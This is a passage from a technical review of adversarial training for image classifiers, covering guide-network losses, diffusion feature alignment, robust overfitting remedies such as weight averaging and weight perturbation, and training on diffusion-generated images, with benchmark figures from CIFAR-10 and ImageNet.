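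Multiplying the scores can help because the gradient of cross-entropy pushes the correct score down and each wrong score up in proportion to its probability. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1, one rival has 0.8 and the other eight classes have 0. The rival has only about 22% of the probability that goes to wrong classes, so most of the upward push goes to classes that have little chance of winning. After multiplication by 10, the rival has 99.7% of that probability, and the attack concentrates on the change most likely to flip the label. Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss in AutoAttack to avoid vanishing gradients, and it also avoids spreading the push across unlikely classes.

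GAIRAT's weights probably made the weakness worse, because they come from the same cross-entropy attack. If PGD fails to break an image, the image gets almost no weight, even if a better attack would break it. Training then does little to move the boundary away from that image. Hitaj and colleagues described the result as subtle gradient masking, and noted that GAIRAT still had some real robustness. With extra training images, a GAIRAT network had about 59% accuracy under AutoAttack, but that figure reflects both the weights and the extra data.

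### A second network as a guide

In TRADES, the network being trained supplies the clean prediction used as a target. A separate guide network can supply it instead. LBGAT, which AdaGAT builds on, trains a small ResNet-18 guide on clean images alongside the larger WRN-34-10 that is meant to become robust. The larger network learns to match its scores on attacked images to the guide's scores on the clean versions, and never uses the correct labels directly.

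The two networks share a squared-error loss, so the guide also moves towards the large network. Liu and colleagues noticed that the large network became more robust when the guide's clean accuracy was somewhat lower. They reasoned that a guide that learns too quickly sets targets the large network cannot follow. AdaGAT therefore adds another term to the guide's loss:

guide: CE(g(x), y) + ‖t(x + δ) − g(x)‖² + λ · ‖t̄(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

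large network: ‖t(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

Here g and t are the scores of the guide and the large network, and the bar means the program treats t as fixed. The last two terms have identical gradients with respect to the guide, so at the recommended λ = 2.5, the added term only makes the pull on the guide 3.5 times as strong. A second version takes the square root of the added term, which keeps the pull from fading as the outputs get closer.

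Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, LBGAT reached 52.23%, AdaGAT 53.59% and the square-root version 53.87%. The best result is less than half a point above TRADES in the same tests. On CIFAR-100 the lead over TRADES was larger, 27.79% against 25.94%, but LBGAT alone achieved two thirds of that gain. Liu and colleagues chose λ = 2.5 as the best setting, although λ = 2 gave slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack. Differences of this size may disappear with a different random seed.

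*D2R* (2025), from the same group, adds a KL divergence between the large network's prediction on the attacked image and the guide's prediction on the clean image, because squared error alone matched the outputs too imprecisely. This brings the method closer to TRADES, which uses the network's own clean prediction instead of the guide's.

### Diffusion representation alignment

A guide can also supply internal features instead of final scores. Huang and colleagues took these features from a diffusion model, which has to recognise the content of a noisy image to restore it. Unlike Yagoda and colleagues, they use the diffusion model only during training, so the finished classifier has no random component and needs no extra computation at prediction time.

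For each training image, the program adds a small, fixed level of noise to the clean version and passes it with its correct label through a diffusion model whose weights do not change. It records the activations near the middle of the model. The classifier processes the attacked version of the same image, and a small projection network converts its features to the same form. The loss is

L = L_TRADES − λ · cos( π(h(x + δ)), d(x_noisy, y) )

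where h gives the classifier's features, π is the projection network, d gives the diffusion features and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1.2 after a search on CIFAR-100 and kept it for the other experiments. Larger values brought no further robustness, because the alignment term began to outweigh the adversarial loss.

Adversarial training makes a network's features more stable under attack but also less varied. Aligning the features with those of a diffusion model is meant to keep the stability while losing less information. Diffusion features were chosen because they are more varied than those of an adversarially trained network and change less under attack than those of an ordinary one.

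Two further experiments help rule out simpler explanations. Huang and colleagues trained the diffusion model's encoder to classify noisy images instead of restoring them, then used its features as the target. With one million generated training images, robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached without alignment. So noisy inputs alone do not produce useful features, and learning to restore the images matters. They also adversarially trained the diffusion encoder itself. It reached 55.76% without generated images, about two points less than a WRN-34-10 with alignment, and each epoch took 1.35 times as long.

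Without generated images, alignment raised the robust accuracy of the WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 from 55.27% to 57.71%, and its clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. This is better than the improved KL loss does on the same network, especially on clean images.

On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues started from networks pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled images. Alignment raised robust accuracy from 49.40% to 51.77% for ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and from 51.62% to 52.95% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Clean accuracy rose by about 2.5 points for both.

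### The gains with generated images

Generated training images raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 far more than any of these losses, so a loss that helps on 50,000 real images may add little once the network trains on millions of generated ones. Huang and colleagues' tests allow a comparison for the improved KL loss and diffusion alignment.

| Method and dataset | Gain without generated images | Gain with generated images |
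|---|---|---|
| Improved KL, CIFAR-10 (WideResNet) | 1.88 points | 0.44 points (20 million) |
| Diffusion alignment, CIFAR-10 (WideResNet) | 2.44 points | 0.55 points (20 million) |
| Diffusion alignment, ImageNet (ConvNeXt-B) | 2.37 points | 2.08 points (4 million) |
| Diffusion alignment, ImageNet (ViT-B/16) | 1.33 points | 0.65 points (4 million) |

On CIFAR-10, both methods lose more than three quarters of their gain when generated images are used. The comparison is not exact, because the network was a WRN-34-10 without generated images and a WRN-28-10 with them. With generated images, the improved KL loss also lowered clean accuracy by 0.28 points, whereas alignment raised it by 0.73.

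Longer training can produce some of the remaining gain without alignment. With one million generated images and 400 epochs, alignment raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%. Training for 800 epochs without alignment reached 63.96%, only 0.13 points lower. In that case alignment mainly saved training time, although clean accuracy was still almost a point higher with it.

Vision transformers kept more of the benefit. With 20 million generated images, alignment raised the robust accuracy of a ViT-B/2 from 66.41% to 67.68%. With 50 million images and longer training, alignment raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% and clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%. Repeated runs with alignment varied by about 0.2 points, so a gain of 0.72 points is probably real. But the CIFAR-10 baselines have no reported spread, and nobody has independently confirmed the results.

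The gains on ImageNet may be larger partly because Huang and colleagues used few generated images there relative to the size of the dataset. The 4 million images they generated are only a few times the size of ImageNet, while the 20 million used for CIFAR-10 are 400 times the size of that dataset. More generated images might reduce the benefit of alignment on ImageNet too.

TRADES remains the standard loss for training with generated images. Huang and colleagues used it both with and without alignment, so their results do not show how much TRADES still adds over plain cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues did not test AdaGAT with generated images, and its small lead over TRADES gives little reason to expect a large gain there.

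Huang and colleagues also measured how many independent feature directions a classifier needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Without generated images, alignment increased this number from 14 to 42, so the network spread information across many more directions. With generated images, the number rose only from 11 to 15, which fits the smaller gain in accuracy.

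## Smoothing labels and weights to prevent overfitting

Mądry and colleagues' wide network fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly but misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. Training for longer widens this gap. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually holds steady or keeps rising even after a network memorises its training set, so researchers train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this practice seriously harms adversarial training.

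### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues repeated PGD training on CIFAR-10 with the usual schedule, which cuts the learning rate (the size of each weight update) at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

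| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy during training (PGD) | Robust accuracy at the end (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The decline is gradual and affects multi-step training too, unlike catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse seen with one-step attacks. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) found that after 200 epochs, their PreActResNet-18 correctly classified 84% of training images under attack but only 43% of test images. In ordinary training, the corresponding gap in clean accuracy stays below ten points.

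The fall in robust accuracy begins when the learning rate is suddenly cut. Rice and colleagues tried several gentler schedules, but the networks still overfitted, and their best robust accuracy was lower than with the sudden cut. Changing the network's width did not prevent overfitting either, though wider networks were more robust both at their best and at the end of training.

### Early stopping

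The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that PGD training stopped this way reached 57.7% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES. When they ran the TRADES code to the end of training instead of stopping early, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. Much of the apparent progress since Mądry and colleagues' work had therefore come from stopping at a better time.

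Choosing the best epoch by test accuracy uses data that should be reserved for the final evaluation. Rice and colleagues showed that the epoch can be chosen using 1,000 held-out training images instead. A PreActResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% at its best epoch.

Early-stopped PGD training falls about one point short of TRADES in robust accuracy, so the conclusion that the two match went too far. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, stopped both methods early and tested them with a set of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. PGD training averaged 50.80% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and TRADES reached 51.91%.

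Early stopping can also sacrifice clean accuracy, which often keeps rising after robust accuracy has peaked. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that the best epoch for one is frequently not the best for the other. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to continue training without robust accuracy declining. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on the size of the weights, cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. None of these, used alone to the end of training, beat early stopping. Only extra training images clearly helped. With 500,000 additional photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best robust accuracy rose to 59.8%. Huang and colleagues consider images generated by diffusion models arguably the most effective remedy so far.

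### Label smoothing

Cross-entropy normally uses a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes a share α of the target and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

smoothed target = (1 − α) · original target + α/K

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the smoothed target is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Under the original target, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's probability rises, and reaches zero only at a probability of 1. Under the smoothed target, the loss is lowest at 0.91. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on an attacked image, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's score is 0.99 − 0.91 = 0.08, so training lowers the score.

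Label smoothing may matter more in adversarial training because an attack can make a cat look slightly more like a dog, while the usual target still gives "cat" a probability of 1. *Soften to Defend* (2024) treats such targets as noisy labels and links robust overfitting to the network memorising them.

Stutz and colleagues (2021) found in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* that even deliberately corrupting labels can prevent robust overfitting, provided the corruption rate is above about 0.3. This is similar to label smoothing, because replacing a label with a random class at rate α, drawn afresh each time, gives an average target exactly equal to the smoothed label. But Gowal and colleagues found that label smoothing gave no improvement in any setting when they trained with extra images labelled by a classifier, although it should have reduced the effect of wrong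 labels.

### Targets from another network

Label smoothing treats all wrong classes alike, although a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. Distillation gets more informative targets from the predictions of a trained network, the teacher. A temperature T controls how soft they are:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

For three classes with scores of 4, 2 and 0, the teacher's probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of T = 1. They soften to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2, and sharpen to 0.98, 0.02 and almost zero at T = 0.5. Low-temperature distillation keeps T low so that the targets still clearly favour one class. This suits adversarially trained teachers, whose predictions tend to be less confident even before softening.

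In self-distillation, the teacher has the same design as the network it trains. *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combines self-distillation with weight averaging. Its published code loads two ResNet-18 teachers, one from ordinary training and one from adversarial training, saved when its robust accuracy was highest. The new network therefore learns partly from a teacher that had not yet overfitted. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) needs no separate teacher because it mixes the labels with the network's own predictions during training.

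Chen and colleagues considered both weight averaging and the ordinarily trained teacher essential. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) disputes this, reporting that distillation from the robust teacher alone can stop robust overfitting with well-chosen settings. When the paper changed the settings for weight averaging, Chen and colleagues' full combination no longer reliably prevented overfitting.

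### Weight averaging

Weight averaging leaves the targets alone and smooths the path that the weights take during training. Alongside the current weights θ, the program keeps a running average θ′ and updates it after every step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Training continues from θ, but the finished classifier uses θ′. At a decay rate τ of 0.995, the newest weights contribute 0.5% of the average, and each older set contributes 0.995 times as much as the next newer set, so the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200 steps. With 128 images per batch, this is about half a pass over CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues applied the 0.995 decay per 1,024 images instead of per step, which makes the average about four epochs long at any batch size.

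They believed nobody had studied how averaging affects robustness, although *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) had appeared a month earlier. They measured the effect of averaging separately from other changes to the same WRN-28-10. The table shows gains over PGD training, with and without 500,000 extra photographs.

| Change | Gain on CIFAR-10 alone | Gain with extra photographs |
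|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 1.41 points | 0.73 points |
| TRADES loss | 1.11 points | 1.04 points |
| Swish, a smooth replacement for ReLU | 0.80 points | 1.13 points |
| Training budget of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 | 1.01 points | 0.36 points |

Averaging also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less. The gains from averaging, TRADES and Swish seem largely independent. On a WRN-34-20, plain PGD training reached 52.91%, and a network with all three reached 56.82%. This increase of 3.9 points is slightly more than the sum of the three separate gains on the smaller network, though the batch size also changed.

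### Why averaging helps more with data augmentation

Data augmentation alters training images at random to make them more varied. Rice and colleagues had found that stronger augmentation brought little benefit beyond early stopping. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that these methods do help when combined with weight averaging. The most effective was CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch from another.

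On a WRN-28-10 with only the usual random shifting and cropping, weight averaging raised robust accuracy from 53.66% to 54.44%. CutMix without averaging reached about 52.5%, which is worse than ordinary cropping, but averaging raised it to 57.50%. On the much larger WRN-70-16, CutMix with averaging reached 60.07%, compared with 57.17% for cropping with averaging.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by treating the running average as an ensemble of networks from different moments in training. Averaging the weights of similar networks has nearly the same effect as averaging their predictions if the output changes almost linearly with the weights. An ensemble works best when its networks are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting makes the later networks worse without CutMix, but with it, robust accuracy stayed level after the learning-rate cut while individual predictions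 kept changing. On 10,000 test images, three snapshots from one CutMix run each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made.

The best decay rates support this explanation. With CutMix, a longer average always gave better results. With cropping alone, accuracy peaked at a decay rate of 0.9925, which averages over about 133 steps. Longer averages did worse because they included more overfitted weights.

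One of their results fits less well with the hypothesis that averaging helps most when overfitting is mild. With no augmentation, not even cropping, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%, a larger gain than with CutMix. Averaging probably both partly repairs a badly overfitted network and combines the strengths of good ones.

CutMix does not suit every network or dataset. It raised the clean accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 84.32% to 86.09% but lowered that of a ResNet-18 from 83.12% to 80.57%, probably because the harder images are difficult for the smaller network to fit. On SVHN, it added only half a point of robust accuracy, since photographs of house numbers often contain several digits and a patch can bring in another one. Mixup gained less than a point on CIFAR-10. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending two images destroys the fine detail that robust classification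 needs, while CutMix preserves it within each patch.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues' method attacks the network's weights as well as its images. It adds a second maximisation to the min-max objective:

min_θ max_v E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

Here v is a change to the weights, chosen to raise the average loss over a whole batch. In each layer, the size of the change is at most a fraction γ of the size of the weights. The limit must be relative because multiplying one ReLU layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the network's output unchanged, so the absolute size of the weights means little.

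For each batch, the program:

1. makes attacked images with 10-step PGD, as usual;
2. takes one gradient step on the weights in the direction that raises the loss on those images, and limits the change to the permitted size;
3. computes the training gradient at the altered weights;
4. removes the alteration and applies the gradient to the original weights.

The second step adds one forward and one backward pass to the eleven of ordinary PGD training, which is consistent with the measured increase of about 8% in training time. With γ = 0.005, the method raised a WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% for PGD training, and by 3.1 points for TRADES. The gain was only half a point when it was added to a method that already used 500,000 extra photographs.

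Weight perturbation also prevented most of the late decline in robust accuracy. After 200 epochs, a PreActResNet-18 trained with PGD had 44.44% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and one trained with weight perturbation at γ = 0.01 had 54.73%. Random changes to the weights did not have this effect. They had to be about 200 times larger to flatten the loss to a similar degree, and at that size they made the network hard to train.

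### Do flat loss surfaces generalise better?

The method is based on the idea that a network generalises better if small changes to its weights barely affect its loss. The test loss is a slightly different function of the weights from the training loss. This difference can produce a large test loss if the training loss rises steeply around the final weights, but it has little effect if the training loss is flat there.

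Wu and colleagues found that a network's loss surface stayed flat during PGD training until robust accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then grew steeper as the gap between training and test accuracy widened. They saw the same pattern with other datasets, network designs and learning-rate schedules. Training methods that produced flatter surfaces also had smaller gaps. Two earlier studies had not found this link, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to the studies' reuse of attacked images made for the original weights. Those images underestimate the loss once the weights change, so Wu and colleagues made new ones for each altered network. Stutz and colleagues also compared flatness with robust test loss across many methods, including TRADES, MART and weight perturbation.

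Wu and colleagues also offer an argument from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of a network with random noise in its weights. The bound is the training error, plus the average rise in training error that the noise causes, plus a term that depends on the number of training images. Weight perturbation limits the worst rise, and therefore the average rise too. But the bound applies to the noisy network, and people use the classifier without the noise.

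Wu and colleagues found that flatness alone does not ensure high test robustness. Early-stopped PGD training had the flattest surface of the methods they compared, but not the highest test robustness, because it had learned less and resisted attacks on only about 60% of training images. Raising γ to 0.02 made the surface flatter still and lowered both training and test robustness. A network that gave every image the same label would have no gap between training and test robustness, so a small gap is valuable only if the network has also learned to resist attacks on its training images.

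Rebuffi and colleagues' committee explanation is another reason to doubt that flatness causes better generalisation. Chen and colleagues attribute the success of weight averaging to flatter solutions, but combining the predictions of two separately trained networks also improved robust accuracy, from 54.44% to 55.69%, without changing either network's loss surface. Flatness therefore seems to be a useful warning sign of overfitting, but the evidence for a causal role is weaker.

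### Penalising correlated weights

In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) start from the same PAC-Bayes theory but question earlier bounds' assumption that the random noise in one weight is independent of the noise in another. They treat the weights as correlated random variables and derive a bound on robust error under ℓ2 attacks that depends on those correlations. Their method, S²O, adds a penalty to the training loss to reduce the correlations.

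Computing the correlations directly is impractical because a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and therefore a trillion pairs. The Laplace approximation estimates the spread of plausible weights from the curvature of the loss. S²O uses it to replace the weight correlations with a much smaller matrix of correlations between the layer's outputs. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries in that matrix.

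Jin and colleagues report that S²O improves robustness both by itself and when added to other training methods, including on vision transformers. These results matter more than the bound, because the theory suggests which quantity to penalise but only tests can show whether the penalty works. Their bound builds on an earlier one that contains the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. If each of 28 layers could double its input, the product would be about 270 million, far too large to give a useful limit on an error rate that cannot exceed 1.

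### When overfitting is harmless

Fitting the training images perfectly does not always hurt robustness. In *benign overfitting*, a network reaches almost zero training loss and still performs well on new data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen in a simplified transformer with one attention layer, which weights each patch of an image, followed by a fixed linear layer. The proof uses artificial images in which one patch contains a signal μ that identifies the class and the others contain only random noise.

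The result depends on the attacker's budget ε for each patch. If ε is small compared with the strength of the signal, ‖μ‖, training proceeds much as it would without attacks, and the network learns to attend to the right patch. At moderate budgets, the perturbations cancel out what the attention layer would have learned. It continues to weight all patches almost equally, so the transformer behaves like a linear classifier and needs more images or a stronger signal. In both cases, the robust test error is at most

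exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − ε/‖μ‖)² )

where C is a constant, d is the number of values in a patch, and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. An attack half as strong as the signal divides the exponent by four. If the bound without an attack were e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, it would rise to e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Once the budget exceeds the signal strength, the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem does not contradict the losses that Rice and colleagues measured, because it applies only when the number of values in each patch is much larger than the square of the number of training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, whose square is 2.5 billion, and each whole image has only 3,072 values. The paper reports experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet that agree with the theory, but the proof does not explain when overfitting would be harmless on datasets of this kind.

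## Training on generated images

Extra training images reduce robust overfitting, but new photographs are expensive to collect and label. Researchers now generate images instead, usually with a diffusion model trained on the same dataset as the classifier. Generated images and the longer training they allow have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 13 percentage points without changing the network's architecture.

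### Why robustness needs more images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved for an artificial problem that learning to resist attacks takes more examples than learning to classify clean images. Each "image" in this problem is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, with label y = +1 or y = −1:

x = y·θ + noise

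The positive class has mean θ and the negative class has mean −θ. Each entry has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Schmidt and colleagues set the length of θ to √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1, and let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4).

One labelled example is then enough to learn a linear classifier that errs on at most 1% of clean images. The classifier uses the example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Averaging about ε²√d such products, up to a constant factor, is enough to keep the error below 1% under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, again up to a constant, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, which is no better than giving every image the same label. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows roughly as √d.

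The reason is that errors in the weights mostly cancel on clean images but add up under attack. Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25. Weights taken from one example contain noise five times as large as the signal. Even so, a new image from the positive class has an average score of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so the classifier is almost always right. The attacker can lower this score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The noise raises that sum to about 40,700, so the attack lowers the score by about 10,200 and succeeds roughly half the time. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1 and the sum to about 11,700, so the attack lowers the score by only about 2,900.

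Schmidt and colleagues also studied a problem in which every input value is either +1 or −1, as a rough model of the nearly black-and-white digits in MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 removes small perturbations completely, and needs no more examples to be robust than to be accurate on clean inputs. The rounding resembles the thresholding filters that Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST network.

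Photographs have no such simple structure, and the theorem does not give the number of images CIFAR-10 would need. But the experiments also suggest that robust accuracy requires more training data than clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy did. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

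### Extra photographs with guessed labels

A network can learn to give the same answer for an image and for slightly altered versions of it without knowing the correct answer. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used this observation in a method they called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use its predictions as labels, known as pseudo-labels, for a larger set of unlabelled images.
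3. Train a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss.

They proved that this works in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem. The learner needs only as many labels as clean accuracy requires, and the remaining examples can be unlabelled. Wrong pseudo-labels do little harm. If 80% are right, the average of each example times its pseudo-label tends towards 0.8θ − 0.2θ = 0.6θ, which points in the same direction as θ and so gives the same predictions.

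For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of which CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset. Most of its pictures belong to none of the ten classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for irrelevant images and used its scores to choose 50,000 pictures per class. They left out any picture close to one in the test set. With these 500,000 extra images, a WRN-28-10 reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under the strongest of several attacks, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the original TRADES network. These tests predate AutoAttack, so the robust accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. A fifth of the extra images gave about half of the gain.

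Carmon and colleagues compared guessed labels with true ones on SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra labelled images. At a budget of 4/255, adding these images with pseudo-labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels raised it to 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), an independent study, also found that unlabelled images gave more than 95% of the improvement that labelled ones did.

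Extra photographs soon became the main difference between the best CIFAR-10 networks. By 2021, the leading network had 65.87% robust accuracy with extra photographs and 57.14% without them. But most datasets have no larger collection to supply more photographs, and the creators of CIFAR-10's source, 80 Million Tiny Images, have withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) therefore asked whether a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10 could supply the extra images.

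### How a diffusion model makes an image

To train a diffusion model, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a training image and adjusts a network to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. It repeats this at many noise levels, from barely visible to overwhelming. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. In a simple version, each step is

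x′ = D + (s′/s) · (x − D)

where x is the current noisy image, D the network's estimate of the clean image, s the current noise level and s′ the next, lower one. If the noise level halves, the image moves halfway towards the estimate. The network then makes a new estimate from the less noisy image. Early estimates are blurry because many different pictures could lie behind so much noise. As the noise decreases, the estimates settle on one picture and gain detail. A different random start leads to a different image. A class-conditional model also receives a label such as "cat", during both training and generation.

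The usual score for generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A program passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image classifier, and records its internal activations. It then summarises each set by the mean m of the activations and their covariance C, which describes how they vary together:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single activation, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones had 4 and 3, the FID would be 1 + 1 = 2. A low score means the two sets look alike as a whole, but the generated images may not be new, since a generator that copied the training set exactly would score zero.

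### The recipe

The procedure that Huang and colleagues and other recent groups follow comes from Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Earlier work had mostly used DDPM, a diffusion model from 2020. Wang and colleagues replaced it with EDM, a 2022 model that needs only about 20 denoising steps and has a lower FID on CIFAR-10 (1.97 instead of 3.17, without class labels), although people cannot see the difference. For CIFAR-10, the recipe is:

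1. **Train the generator** on the 50,000 training images, with their labels. No other images enter the process.
2. **Generate** 500,000 images for each class. On four A100 graphics processors, this takes about 11 hours for all 5 million.
3. **Label** each image with the class that the generator received. If the generator is not class-conditional, an ordinary classifier supplies pseudo-labels.
4. **Filter** the images. An ordinary WRN-28-10 scores each one, and the program keeps the top 20% for each class, which leaves 1 million. Wang and colleagues skip this step when they use more than a million images.
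5. **Mix** real and generated images in every batch, with 30% real images when there are 1 million generated ones and 20% when there are more.
6. **Train** with a 10-step PGD attack, the TRADES loss at β = 5, label smoothing of 0.1 and weight averaging.

An epoch still consists of 50,000 images, however many the generator has made, so it takes no longer than before. With 1 million generated images, each epoch uses 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones. A run of 2,400 epochs with 20 million generated images uses each real image about 480 times and each generated one about five times.

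### What generated images add

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) expanded the work on generators that Rebuffi and colleagues published the same year, and used up to 100 million DDPM images. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) also found diffusion models more useful than other generators. Its WRN-34-10 reached 60.60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network of the same size trained with 10 million generated images reached 77.80%.

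The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for two common networks. WRN-28-10 has 36 million weights and WRN-70-16 has 267 million.

| Generated images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44% | 57.14% |
| 1 million from DDPM (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million from DDPM (Gowal and colleagues) | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 1 million from EDM (Wang and colleagues) | 63.35% | 65.54% |
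| 20 million from EDM (Wang and colleagues) | 67.31% | not reported |
| 50 million from EDM (Wang and colleagues) | 67.17% | 70.69% |

The networks with more images also trained for longer, so the images are not the only cause of these differences. But the WRN-28-10 trained for 2,400 epochs with 20 million images and only 1,600 with 50 million, which probably explains why it did slightly worse with the larger set. Still, the gain is far bigger than any from a new loss or training attack alone. Gowal and colleagues' small ResNet-18 reached 58.50% with 100 million generated images, more than the WRN-70-16 reached without them.

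Generated images improved clean accuracy as well as robust accuracy, unlike a higher β in TRADES. The best WRN-70-16 labelled 93.25% of clean images correctly, compared with 85.29% for the one trained on real images alone. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), all the top robust networks on RobustBench now use generated data.

Generated images also improve robustness on other datasets of small images. With 50 million generated images, Wang and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on SVHN from 56.83% to 64.01%. On CIFAR-100, their WRN-70-16 reached 42.67%, compared with 30.03% for an earlier network of the same size trained without generated images.

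Early results on ImageNet were much weaker. Gowal and colleagues added 5 million generated images and raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 44.44% to 45.30%, while a ResNet-50 gained less than 0.2 points. Huang and colleagues later obtained larger gains with 4 million images from a newer generator. Without their alignment method, robust accuracy rose from 49.40% to 54.34% for ConvNeXt-B and from 51.62% to 54.88% for ViT-B/16. Their networks were already pretrained, so the newer generator may not fully explain the larger gains.

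### Quality, quantity and mixing

To test how image quality affects robustness, Wang and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. Images made in 5 steps had an FID of 35.54 and gave a robust accuracy of 57.78% on a WRN-28-10, which was still better than using no generated images. With 10 steps, the FID fell to 2.48 and robust accuracy rose to 62.81%. The best setting, 20 steps, gave an FID of 1.82 and a robust accuracy of 63.35%. Further steps slightly worsened both numbers. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding bad images, and lowering an already low FID adds little.

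The number of generated images affects robust accuracy up to a point. The next table shows the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 after 400 epochs and at the epoch that performed best on held-out images.

| Generated images | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
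| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

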